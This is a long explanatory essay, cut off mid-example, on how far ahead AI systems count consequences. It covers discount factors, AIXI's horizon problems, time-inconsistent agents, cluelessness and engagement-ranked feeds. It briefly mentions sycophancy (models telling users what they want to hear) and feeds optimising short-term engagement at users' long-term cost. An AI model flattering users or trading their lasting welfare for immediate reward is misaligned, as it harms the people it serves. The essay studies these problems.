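# Over what time span should an AI system count the consequences of its actions?

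## What a time horizon is, and the proposal to make it a requirement

A time horizon is the stretch of future time whose consequences count when someone chooses an action or judges it afterwards. Every AI system that learns from results has one, whether or not its designers wrote it down. A chess program learns from the result of the game, a video app from whether the viewer watched to the end, and a chatbot from the rating a person gives its answer. The consequences of a chess move end with the game, but a video or a piece of medical advice can have effects for months after the last measurement used in training.

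In *Architectural Wisdom*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Chang (2026) wants designers to choose deliberately how far ahead a system counts consequences. He would require the system to evaluate them over the horizon "on which the action's real effects unfold", and to preserve its failures so that they can be corrected later. He opens with a patient who takes a pain reliever for a bad back. The pain stops, so the treatment appears to have worked if only the next few hours count. But the injury keeps getting worse, and the patient no longer feels the pain that signaled it.

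### What Chang asks for

The paper condenses a chapter of a book that Chang is still writing. Its central idea is a layer of software above the part of a system that optimises. Chang calls it a wisdom layer, without claiming that it is virtuous or conscious. Before the system acts, this layer must determine how far ahead consequences count, whose welfare counts, and which losses would be irreversible.

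The horizon must be explicit. It must also be what Chang calls nondegenerate: nobody may silently set it to zero, treat it as irrelevant or trade it away before the system has recorded that decision and the reason for it. And it has to enter the objective before any optimisation starts. Chang writes this as a transform,

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

where U is the original objective (minutes watched, say), H the horizon, R the boundary around the people whose welfare counts, and I the boundary around irreversible losses. The optimiser receives U′ in place of U. Chang then adds a check on what he calls horizon adequacy: does the objective cover the time over which its consequences unfold, and has the system kept its failures on record? He keeps the result apart from five other checks instead of averaging them, so that a good mark for auditability cannot make up for a horizon that is too short.

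Chang has not yet specified the function T or given a way to compute horizon adequacy, and he reports no experiment. He says so openly and leaves both the formulas and the experiments to later work. A designer who accepted the requirement today could write down a time horizon but would not know how to tell whether it was right.

The wording is also somewhat loose. A designer who sets a horizon of one step, records the choice and justifies it meets the demand for an explicit, nondegenerate horizon but breaks the rule that consequences count for as long as they unfold.

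The looser reading has precedents. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper on public policy for systems that learn by trial and error, treats the horizon as a choice that designers make and must document, and argues that a longer one isn't inherently better. In its example, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may drive well below the speed limit to prepare for congestion miles ahead, angering the drivers behind it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a form for designers, with fields for the planning horizon and the dates over which the reward function is active.

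In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) asked developers to state whose welfare a system optimises, over what horizon and according to which values. They want more weight on long-term well-being but see a risk of paternalism, since what users prefer in the moment can conflict with what someone else thinks is good for them. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) would have a system work out which objectives apply before it optimises any of them. They list delayed and unverifiable feedback among the reasons why that is hard.

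Chang supports his requirement with three claims about time. Social media platforms optimise engagement over minutes and miss effects that unfold over years. Language models without persistent memory cannot learn why their earlier reasoning failed, a problem he addresses in separate work on failure records. And people label outcomes as success or failure too early, like the neighbours in the Taoist parable of a farmer whose good and bad luck keep reversing.

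Chang calls such early labelling "often a horizon error". Yet in the table that matches each of his cases to the checks it supports, he ticks auditability for the farmer and leaves the horizon column blank. The blank is defensible because the farmer's neighbours judge too soon, which is a different fault from having an objective that stops too soon and needs a different remedy. The word "horizon" has more than one meaning here, and the vocabulary of machine learning helps to distinguish them.

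### How training puts a number on the future

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a *reward* (a number that scores what happened) and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. An *episode* is one run of this process from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a browsing session. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment onwards, and training favours the actions with the highest expected return.

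The end of an episode can act as a time horizon. Rewards after the last step add nothing to the return, so an app whose designers treat each browsing session as an episode gives no weight to anything that happens after the session ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes four arrangements. A task can last a fixed number of steps, run until it reaches a terminal state, or go on indefinitely with later rewards counting for less. In the fourth, the designer maximises the long-run average reward instead of the sum.

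The shrinking comes from a *discount factor*, a number g between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + g³·r₄ + …

With g = 0 the system is *myopic*, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. With g close to 1 the future counts almost as much as the present. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of g = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. It also interprets 1 − g as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so g need not represent impatience.

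Designers often pick g for reasons unrelated to impatience or endings. Any g below 1 keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite, and the standard algorithms then converge. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, note that in some applications the discount factor is merely an artificial parameter that serves the algorithm. Chang objects to this kind of unstated choice, in which someone tunes g until training is stable and in doing so also sets how much next month matters.

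*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a common rule of thumb for how far a given g reaches, the *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − g) steps. For g = 0.99 that is about 100 steps. The rule is rough, since a reward 100 steps away still keeps about 37% of its weight, and the weight drops below 1% only after about 460 steps.

Suppose a feed shows one item every ten seconds, and its designers train it with g = 0.99 per item. The effective horizon is 100 items, or about 17 minutes. A day contains 8,640 ten-second steps, so an effect one day later has a weight of 0.99⁸⁶⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁸, in the return. No realistic harm would matter at that weight. To extend the effective horizon to one day, the designers would need a g of about 0.99988.

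This calculation assumes that steps are counted around the clock. If they are counted only while the person is scrolling, and the person scrolls for half an hour a day, the next day's session starts 180 steps later and has a weight of 0.16. If each session is its own episode, the next day's session has a weight of exactly zero. So g = 0.99 can lead to three very different treatments of the next day, and a designer who documents the horizon has to state the value of g, what counts as a step, and where an episode ends.

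### Four times that are easy to confuse

The *effect span* is the time over which an action's consequences actually occur, and designers can be wrong about it. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards count for or against an action during training. Episode boundaries and the discount factor both limit it. *Feedback delay* is the time between an action and when a person or automatic test judges its result. *Memory span* is how long a system keeps a usable record of what it did and why it failed.

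In these terms, Chang complains that social media's optimisation horizon is much shorter than its effect span. His complaint about language models without persistent memory concerns memory span, and it would still apply if their objective extended a century ahead. The farmer's neighbours have a feedback delay that is too short. A designer who fixes one of these faults may leave the other two unchanged.

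A longer feedback delay makes evidence harder to collect and use. Diary studies and panels that follow people over time are hard to scale, as Denton and colleagues point out. It is also hard to trace an outcome in someone's life to one behaviour of one model, and the evidence usually arrives after developers have built the model. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, describes how developers usually avoid these problems by training on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. They can measure engagement and perceived helpfulness at every turn of a conversation, without waiting a year to assess the person's well-being. But training can improve the proxy while the real outcome stays the same or gets worse.

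Experiments also show that memory and optimisation horizon are distinct. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measured them separately. They define a policy's memory length as the amount of recent history its actions depend on, and credit assignment length as the smallest number of future steps over which the better action starts to earn more reward than the alternatives. In a simple maze that requires a long memory but only one step of credit assignment, transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, coped with memory lengths of 1,500 steps. They brought no improvement on tasks that require long credit assignment. A system can therefore remember an event from long ago and still fail to learn that it caused today's result.

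The horizon a designer states can also differ from the one training achieves. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that an objective may give a distant outcome plenty of weight while the learning method fails to credit the action that caused it. Many methods keep a fading record of recent actions and divide each new reward among them. An action that has faded from the record gets almost no credit, however large g is. A high discount factor is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned anything about the long run.

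### One action, several verdicts

An action might be worth +1 today and −0.05 on every later day, while doing nothing is worth 0. After n later days, the action's total value is 1 − 0.05n, which reaches zero at 20 days and keeps falling.

With daily discounting and no end date, the value of the action is

1 − 0.05·(g + g² + g³ + …) = 1 − 0.05·g/(1 − g)

This is positive whenever g/(1 − g) is less than 20, which means g is below 20/21, or about 0.952. At that value of g, the effective horizon is 21 days, so the two ways of counting roughly agree on how far ahead a designer has to look.

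| What counts | Value of the action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Today only | +1.00 | take it |
| Today and 7 later days | +0.65 | take it |
| Today and 20 later days | 0 | break-even |
| Today and 30 later days | −0.50 | decline |
| Today and 365 later days | −17.25 | decline |
| No end date, g = 0.9 per day | +0.55 | take it |
| No end date, g = 20/21 per day | 0 | break-even |
| No end date, g = 0.99 per day | −3.95 | decline |

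The facts are the same in every row. A system that uses a discount factor of 0.9 per day would approve an action that loses more than 17 units in a year, though that factor may not look reckless.

It also matters when the action is reviewed and how long the system keeps its records. A reviewer who looks at the result after a week sees a total of +0.65 and records a success. This is a *horizon error*, a wrong verdict on an action because the verdict came before the deciding consequences. A reviewer who waits a month sees that the total is negative. But if the system has by then discarded its record of what it did on the first day, the reviewer can't see what caused the small daily loss.

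A longer horizon can lead to worse choices than a shorter one, as a small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. Going left gives an immediate reward of 10, while going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Over the whole run left is better, by 10 to 0. With a discount factor g, right is worth 50g − 50g², which exceeds 10 when g is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising g from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore lengthens the horizon but changes the preferred choice from left to right, because the gain of 50 now counts for enough to outweigh left's 10 while the later loss is still discounted too heavily. This counts in favour of Chang's strict rule that the horizon should extend until the effects stop, since extending it only part of the way can do harm.

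For some problems, mathematicians can say exactly when a horizon is long enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, as a threshold above which whatever is optimal stays optimal as g moves closer to 1. The threshold is 20/21 in the daily example and about 0.72 in the left-or-right example. They prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold, because the difference in value between two fixed ways of behaving is a ratio of polynomials in g. Unless that difference is zero throughout, it can change sign only finitely many times, and raising g further after the last change doesn't affect which choice is best.

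*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the nearest thing available to a formula for whether a horizon is long enough. It computes a safe bound on the threshold from the number of states in the problem, how large the rewards can get, and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. This is of limited help in practice, because it requires a problem already modelled as a finite set of states with whole-number rewards, and nobody has such a model of a person's life after an evening on a video app. Even with such a model, the horizon may be enormous. The paper cites constructions in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows on the order of 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states, which is about a million steps at 60 states.

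A designer also can't avoid the choice by picking a neutral way of counting. Meinert and colleagues conclude that each standard option reduces the weight of some consequences. A fixed cut-off ignores whatever comes after it. Under discounting, an immediate benefit B outweighs a penalty C that arrives d steps later whenever B > gᵈ·C, so with g = 0.99 a benefit of 0.05 now outweighs a penalty of 1,000 that arrives a thousand steps later. Average reward counts the daily cost of 0.05 correctly, since that cost never ends, but a single disaster of finite size has no effect on an average over endless time. For outcomes that a system should avoid no matter when they might occur, Meinert and colleagues recommend an explicit constraint rather than a large penalty. Chang similarly keeps irreversible loss separate from the horizon.

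### Whether a more capable system would lengthen its own horizon

Chang takes especially seriously one objection to his whole scheme, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. The thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers the people it affects and avoids irreversible losses without any special layer, because all of these affect its ability to achieve whatever goal it has. A horizon requirement would then help only weak systems, and would become redundant as systems improved. Chang grants that smarter systems handle long horizons better on average.

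He replies that intelligence works within a goal, so as long as the objective stays fixed, more optimisation does not give a system the authority to question it. In the daily example with g = 0.9, the action is worth +0.55. A weak learner might sometimes miss it, but a strong learner that forecasts every future loss perfectly will take it every time, because under that objective the gain outweighs the losses. Better forecasting improves the estimate of what happens on day 200 but does not change the weight the designers gave that day.

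Chang also appeals to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any final goal. This shows that a highly intelligent system could have a short-sighted objective, but not that training will produce one. His remaining evidence is that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or in their interests) and other familiar failures have persisted while models became far more capable. He concedes that the boundary is blurred, since a system that learns from human deliberation may pick up habits that look like wisdom.

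In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 language models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some versions of the question set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still picked the larger sum in about half of those cases, and its answers depended largely on the order of the options. Only the strongest commercial models in the test, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time.

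That gives the objection only limited support, because the deadline was in the prompt. More capable models were better at complying with a horizon they were given, but the test did not measure whether a model would choose a suitable horizon for itself. On a standard questionnaire about smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards, the language models were more patient than people, with discount rates three to eight times lower. The patience was not stable, though, because reasoning step by step before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present and one with 8 billion more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that designers should control temporal preference explicitly rather than rely on whatever preference training happens to produce.

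## A theoretical agent with no natural end date

AIXI is an extreme case for testing the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out for itself how far ahead to look. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined this idealised learner with unlimited computing power in 2000, as a mathematical account of perfect intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats universal AI of this kind as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. No real computer can run AIXI, but its problems with time horizons are instructive because they aren't due to a lack of computing power.

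### What AIXI has to be told

AIXI deals with the world in steps. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how its world works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. It values a plan as

sum over those programs of 2^(−program length) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

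where k is the current step and m is the last step that counts. It takes the first action of the best plan and starts again.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the theoretical agent AIXI as nearly parameter-free. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) says the only significant arbitrary choice in the model is m, the agent's lifespan. Better forecasting can't determine what m should be.

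### Hutter's options

A fixed lifetime is the simplest choice. If the designers know that the agent will run for m steps, adding up the rewards through step m is exactly right. They usually don't know, because how long people keep a system running depends on how well it performs.

Geometric discounting with a constant factor g suits an agent that survives each step with probability g. It needs no end date, but by choosing g the designer also chooses a time scale of 1/(1 − g) steps, which stays the same however old the agent gets. Hutter writes, "Every damping introduces a time scale," where damping means any scheme that shrinks later rewards. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) points out that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. Even an ideal learner choosing between slot machines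 can settle permanently on the worse machine, because the discounted benefit of learning more no longer outweighs the expected loss from another try.

Power-law discounting gives step k a weight of roughly 1/k², counted from the agent's first step, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter found this appealing because people of age k rarely plan for much more than the next k years. A designer still has to choose the exponent, which determines whether the agent looks ahead by its own age or ten times that. Hutter thought the scheme might serve every practical need, but as a theorist he was uncomfortable with building in any such limit.

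The table uses Hutter's measure of the horizon, which is the number of steps that hold half of all the remaining weight. For g = 0.99, that is 69 steps, while the rule of thumb 1/(1 − g) gives 100.

| Scheme | Weight of step k | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of a million steps | 1 until the end, then 0 | about 500,000 | about 495,000 |
| Geometric, g = 0.99 | 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 69 |
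| Power law | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Slower than any power law | 1/(k·ln²k) | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

In 2003, Hutter favoured universal discounting, which gives step k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. A step whose number has a short description keeps a fair amount of weight however distant it is, so step 1,000,000,000 counts for more than a step whose number is about as large but looks random. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. But no program can compute K in general, and its values depend somewhat on the programming language, so a designer could not use this scheme in a real system as it stands.

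Hutter raised another drawback of very long horizons in his first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He could prove that AIXI's model of the world becomes accurate only when the agent's history is much longer than its horizon. An agent that counts rewards to the end of a long life, or forever, never meets that condition.

### The agent that works forever

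The remaining option is to let m go to infinity and count everything. To show what can go wrong, Hutter describes a world in which the agent either works for no reward or takes a holiday for a reward of 1 per step. It has to work first, and r uninterrupted steps of work earn it r² steps of holiday.

With a lifetime of 110 steps, the best plan is to work for 10 steps and rest for 100, since 10 + 10² = 110. The total reward is 100. Splitting the work into repeated cycles of two steps of work and four of rest earns only 72. As the lifetime grows, the best plan earns a larger share of the maximum and starts resting later.

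| Lifetime | Steps of work | Total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| No end | all of them | 0 | 0 |

After r steps of work, working one more step delays the holiday by one step and makes it 2r + 1 steps longer. An agent with an end date eventually runs out of time to use the extra steps, but an agent without one always gains by working another step, so it never stops. It therefore earns the worst possible total, while the two-and-four routine would have earned two thirds of a point per step forever. Hutter stresses that AIXI's learning isn't at fault, because an agent that knew the rules of this world perfectly from the start would fail in the same way.

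His 2006 paper has a simpler version. The agent can claim a single reward, once, and it receives (k − 1)/k if it claims at step k: 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100. Waiting always gains a little, so without an end date the agent never claims. Under a discount factor g, waiting one more step pays only if

g·k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to k² < 1/(1 − g)

With g = 0.99 the agent claims its reward at about step 10, and with g = 0.9999 at about step 100. Discounting stops the agent from delaying forever, but the designer sets the length of the wait by choosing g, and nothing about the task makes 10 steps better than 100.

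Two policies can also have the same infinite total even when one is better at every finite horizon. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that earns reward for reducing its uncertainty about an alarm. Inspecting is the better policy at every finite horizon and under every proper discount. But every policy eventually collects the same two bits of information, so an agent that maximises the infinite total has no reason to inspect.

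Hutter was unsure whether any sufficiently large and simple number of steps, such as 2^(2^16), would do as the horizon, or whether choosing the horizon would turn out to be a central problem for planning in any AI system. He conjectured that letting the horizon go to infinity works in worlds where rewards at different times depend less on each other than the working agent's do, but he had no proof.

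### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent can postpone forever even if it looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose the agent in the claiming game looks two steps ahead, and this window moves forward with it. At every step, claiming next time is worth slightly more than claiming now, and both options fall within the window, so the agent always waits. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, analyse an agent of this kind that plans to collect a reward of 2/3 on its second move, changes its mind when that move comes, and earns zero forever. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth use the same sort of moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

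Such an agent is *time-inconsistent*: it drops its earlier plan because time has passed, without having learned anything new. Many people do the same with money. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe this behaviour, weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + c·d) for some constant c. With c = 0.2:

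| When the person chooses | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days ahead | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | wait for $110 |
| On the day | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | take $100 |

A constant discount factor can't produce this switch. Waiting one extra day multiplies the value by g whether the day is tomorrow or next month, so someone with g = 0.95 always waits for the $110 and someone with g = 0.9 never does.

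Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if the weights it uses at any later age are proportional to the weights it gave those same future steps at the start. Proportional weights are enough because rescaling all the weights together leaves every comparison unchanged. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. If the designer instead fixes a weight for each date, any set of weights is consistent. A fixed lifetime is therefore consistent, and so is Hutter's power law, because its weights depend on the time since the agent's first step, not on the distance from the present.

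An agent told to optimise until a fixed date, such as 31 December, can keep to its plan. If its horizon is "the next 30 days", renewed every morning, the window keeps moving and the agent can go on postponing what it planned to do.

Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss from inconsistent weights by the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do little damage. An agent that knows its weights will change can also treat its future selves as opponents in a game and plan around their choices. In their two-step example, this keeps the agent from earning nothing, but it leaves two stable plans with different rewards, 1/2 and 2/3, and the method does not always identify a unique plan.

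Recent theory still takes the discount weights as given. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) develops another universal agent and extends its results from geometric discounting to other time-consistent schemes, if the weights shrink faster than a geometric sequence. That condition excludes power-law discounting, which gives the agent a growing horizon. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) presents this growing horizon as an effective way for an agent to discount.

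### Doing without a discount factor

Average reward needs no discount factor, and it would stop AIXI from working forever, since that plan averages zero. But because no finite loss affects an endless average, an agent can behave arbitrarily badly for a million steps before switching to the best policy, provided it can still recover. Average reward also fails on tasks that end. If a task gives no reward after it ends, every policy has a long-run average of zero, so the criterion cannot distinguish a good policy from a terrible one, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

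The long-run average reward doesn't always exist. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, the agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0, and so on, and the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Hutter also proves that if the long-run average and the discounted value of the distant future (scaled so that the weights sum to 1) both converge, they converge to the same number. This holds for any discount scheme whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. When both limits exist, the choice of discount therefore doesn't affect how well the agent is ultimately doing, only what happens before then.

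Blackwell optimality is stricter than average optimality. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it stays optimal at every g above the Blackwell discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that every such policy also has the best possible average reward. The criterion can also separate policies whose averages are tied. If one route gives a reward of 2 immediately and another gives it a step later, with no rewards afterward, both average zero and total 2, but only the faster route is Blackwell-optimal.

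This criterion sets no limit on how much an agent will sacrifice for a permanent gain. A Blackwell-optimal agent will accept a loss of a million now in return for a permanent gain of 0.001 per step, although it needs a billion steps to break even. Some problems also have no Blackwell-optimal policy. The guarantee for finite problems does not cover AIXI, which treats its entire history as its state. In the claiming game, the best time to claim is about the square root of 1/(1 − g), which keeps getting later as g approaches 1, so no policy stays optimal.

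A learner faces a further obstacle, which *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) illustrates with two policies. One earns 2 per step in the long run and the other earns 2 + θ, where θ is small and unknown. The second policy is better if θ is even slightly above zero, but the first is better if θ is exactly zero, because it earns more at the start. No finite amount of data can show that θ is exactly zero, so the learner can't rule out a tiny permanent effect that would change which policy is better. Boone and Tuynman construct an algorithm whose chance of recommending the wrong policy shrinks towards zero, but in a case like this it can never certify that it has found the right one.

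These difficulties mostly disappear when every task has a finite length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning problem given to a model as one such task. For any finite collection of these tasks, a single value of g below 1 is close enough to 1 for all of them, and a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total.

### Whether later effects should count for less

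The mathematics does not determine the weights, so the designer needs some reason for choosing them. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish two things that a discount factor can represent. One is the value of time itself, as when someone prefers a reward sooner. The other is the chance that the process will end for reasons outside the agent's control, as when someone shuts down a robot or an engine fails.

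*Pure time preference* is a preference for earlier benefits merely because they are earlier. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments in this way is ethically indefensible. Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that the usual defences of a social discount rate appeal to other considerations, such as uncertainty, which correlate only roughly with time. We should give an unreliable forecast a lower probability, but some distant effects are more certain than some near ones. Pure time preference also differs from discounting for uncertainty because it applies even to effects that are certain. At a rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs a billion certain deaths 425 years from now.

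Lattimore and Hutter describe a technical counterpart to Parfit's advice, in which the agent does not discount and its model of the environment represents the risk that a delayed reward never arrives. This is more accurate than a constant g whenever the risk depends on what the agent does. It also answers an objection to Ramsey, that an agent without time preference would put off every benefit forever. An agent with a real 1% chance of ending at each step claims its reward at about step 10, even without a preference for the present.

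However, the survival argument has a gap when the consequences fall on someone else. Lattimore and Hutter state its assumption that the agent will die with a certain probability at each step "and not care about the future after death". That may be reasonable for an agent collecting its own rewards. But if a chatbot gives bad medical advice and goes offline the next day, the patient may live with the result for years. Designers who justify g by the chance that an interaction ends are estimating how long the system will collect rewards, but they need to estimate how long its effects will last.

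### Effects that nobody can foresee

A designer who gives later effects their full weight still has to know what they are. The philosopher James Lenman raised this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences determine which actions are right. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) summarises his objection as the claim that we are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of our actions. Holding a door for a stranger may change when that stranger later conceives a child, and therefore which child is born and everything the child's descendants do. The effect span of holding the door has no obvious end, and nobody can foresee more than its first few minutes.

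Hilary Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that cases like this, which she calls simple cluelessness, are harmless because we may treat the unforeseeable good and bad outcomes as equally likely. The essay *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of saving a stranger's life today, which we have no reason to think is more likely to cause a genocide thousands of years from now than to prevent one. Suppose an action is worth +1 now and will later bring about either +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. The later effects cancel in expectation, so the action's expected value is +1. Hutter similarly guessed that rewards too distant for AIXI to forecast reliably would act like random disturbances, with less and less influence on its choice.

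Greaves thinks complex cases are a real problem. In these cases, we have some reasons to believe one option is systematically better in the long run, other reasons to believe the opposite, and no way to weigh them against each other. She has charity in mind, but the same problem arises when a model writes a beginner's code. This may free the person to learn more interesting things or prevent them from learning to program. We can't assume these effects cancel, and a slight imbalance would matter. In the numerical example, if the chance of the bad outcome is 50.1% instead of 50%, the expected later effect is −2 and the action is worth −1 overall.

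*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Another reply, which builds on a distinction by the philosopher David Lewis, is more optimistic about near-term good. It separates effects that depend on a fragile chain of circumstances from effects that would follow under a wide range of conditions, and holds that we can often be confident about the second kind. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on an unusual theory of belief. Philosophers often describe complex cases with imprecise credences, which are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Trammell sketches a treatment without them and concludes that the standard tools of decision theory still can't handle cluelessness.

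The reply from indifference seems right for the stranger at the door, and it means that a designer doesn't have to trace every effect to the end of time. It doesn't help with the effects that worry critics of AI systems, such as dependence or lost skills, because in those cases we do have reasons that point in different directions.

### What remains of "count effects as long as they last"

Taken literally, Chang's rule can't judge effects that never end. The designer must add an end date, a set of weights or an average, and the rule provides no way to choose among them. But many unending effects are easy to judge. In the example with the small daily loss, every horizon beyond 20 days gives the same verdict. A designer could therefore extend the horizon until the verdict stops changing, then check that nothing foreseeable would change it back. For Hutter's working agent, the best plan changes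 with every extension, so the designer at least learns that the objective needs an end date from another source.

Cluelessness limits this test to effects that someone can estimate. The designer would then need to record why the horizon ends where it does. If the effects have ended, or the remaining ones are as likely to be good as bad, the designer can treat the horizon as final. If there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad later effects, and no evidence yet to weigh them, the horizon is provisional, and someone has to keep looking for that evidence after the system is in use.

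## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed is a list of posts or videos that a platform picks and orders for each user. To do this, most large platforms rely heavily on predicted *engagement*, meaning actions they can count, such as clicking, watching, replying and sharing. Unlike AIXI, a feed has several natural points at which to stop counting consequences. The platform stops recording how a person responds to one video when the next begins, the session ends, and engineers usually end their experiments within a few weeks.

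### How the ranking works

Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video feed, ranks videos in a typical sequence. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model first narrows the choice to roughly 10 to 100 videos for each person. Other models then predict how relevant and valuable the person will find each video. The system combines these predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring videos first.

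The score is often a weighted sum. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give the version used at Pinterest, a platform where people collect and save images:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + … + wₙ·pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a save or a click, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action.

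Suppose the weights are 1 for watching to the end, 5 for a reply and 3 for a share. A gardening tip with probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.71. A clip of two neighbours shouting at each other, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.08 and 0.04, scores 1.02. The clip ranks first because people are more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to finish it.

The platform records what people do with the items they see and trains its next models on those records. To choose between two versions, engineers run an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign some users to the new version and compare their activity with that of users on the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about such tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from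 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts three days to three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most last two weeks or less.

Suppose clips of shouting neighbours make people tired of the app after three months. The score has no term for that. Retraining doesn't correct it, because the records show views, replies and shares, and people who have left the app add no new records. The A/B test could detect the problem, since the group that sees more of these clips would gradually become less active, but the engineers have usually ended the test and launched the new version by then. If the clips make people sleep badly without driving them away, the harm never appears in the data.

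In the first section's terms, the score has an optimisation horizon of one item, while the A/B test has a feedback delay of a week or two. A longer test would improve the choice between versions, but each version would still rank items by their immediate effects.

The experts at the workshop said that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. Engineers need about 13 times as many users to detect an effect 28% as large as they would to detect the full effect with the same confidence.

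A quick gain can also hide a slow loss. Suppose a change raises activity by 0.4% immediately but also causes a loss that grows to 1%, half of it in the first month. After two weeks the engineers see a net gain of about 0.12%. The gain disappears on about day 22, and after three months activity is down by almost 0.5%.

### A recommender that looks one step ahead

Too short a horizon can reduce engagement itself. In an example by Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, a system recommends items to an anonymous user, one after another. Each time the user likes an item, the system earns a reward of 1 and may recommend another. The first time the user dislikes one, the user leaves and the session ends. (*Churn* is the industry's word for users leaving.)

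Half of the users are of type 1 and half are of type 2, but the system can't tell which type it has. It can recommend from two categories, and it knows how likely each type is to like them:

| | Type 1 users | Type 2 users |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Category B | 0.79 | 0.81 |

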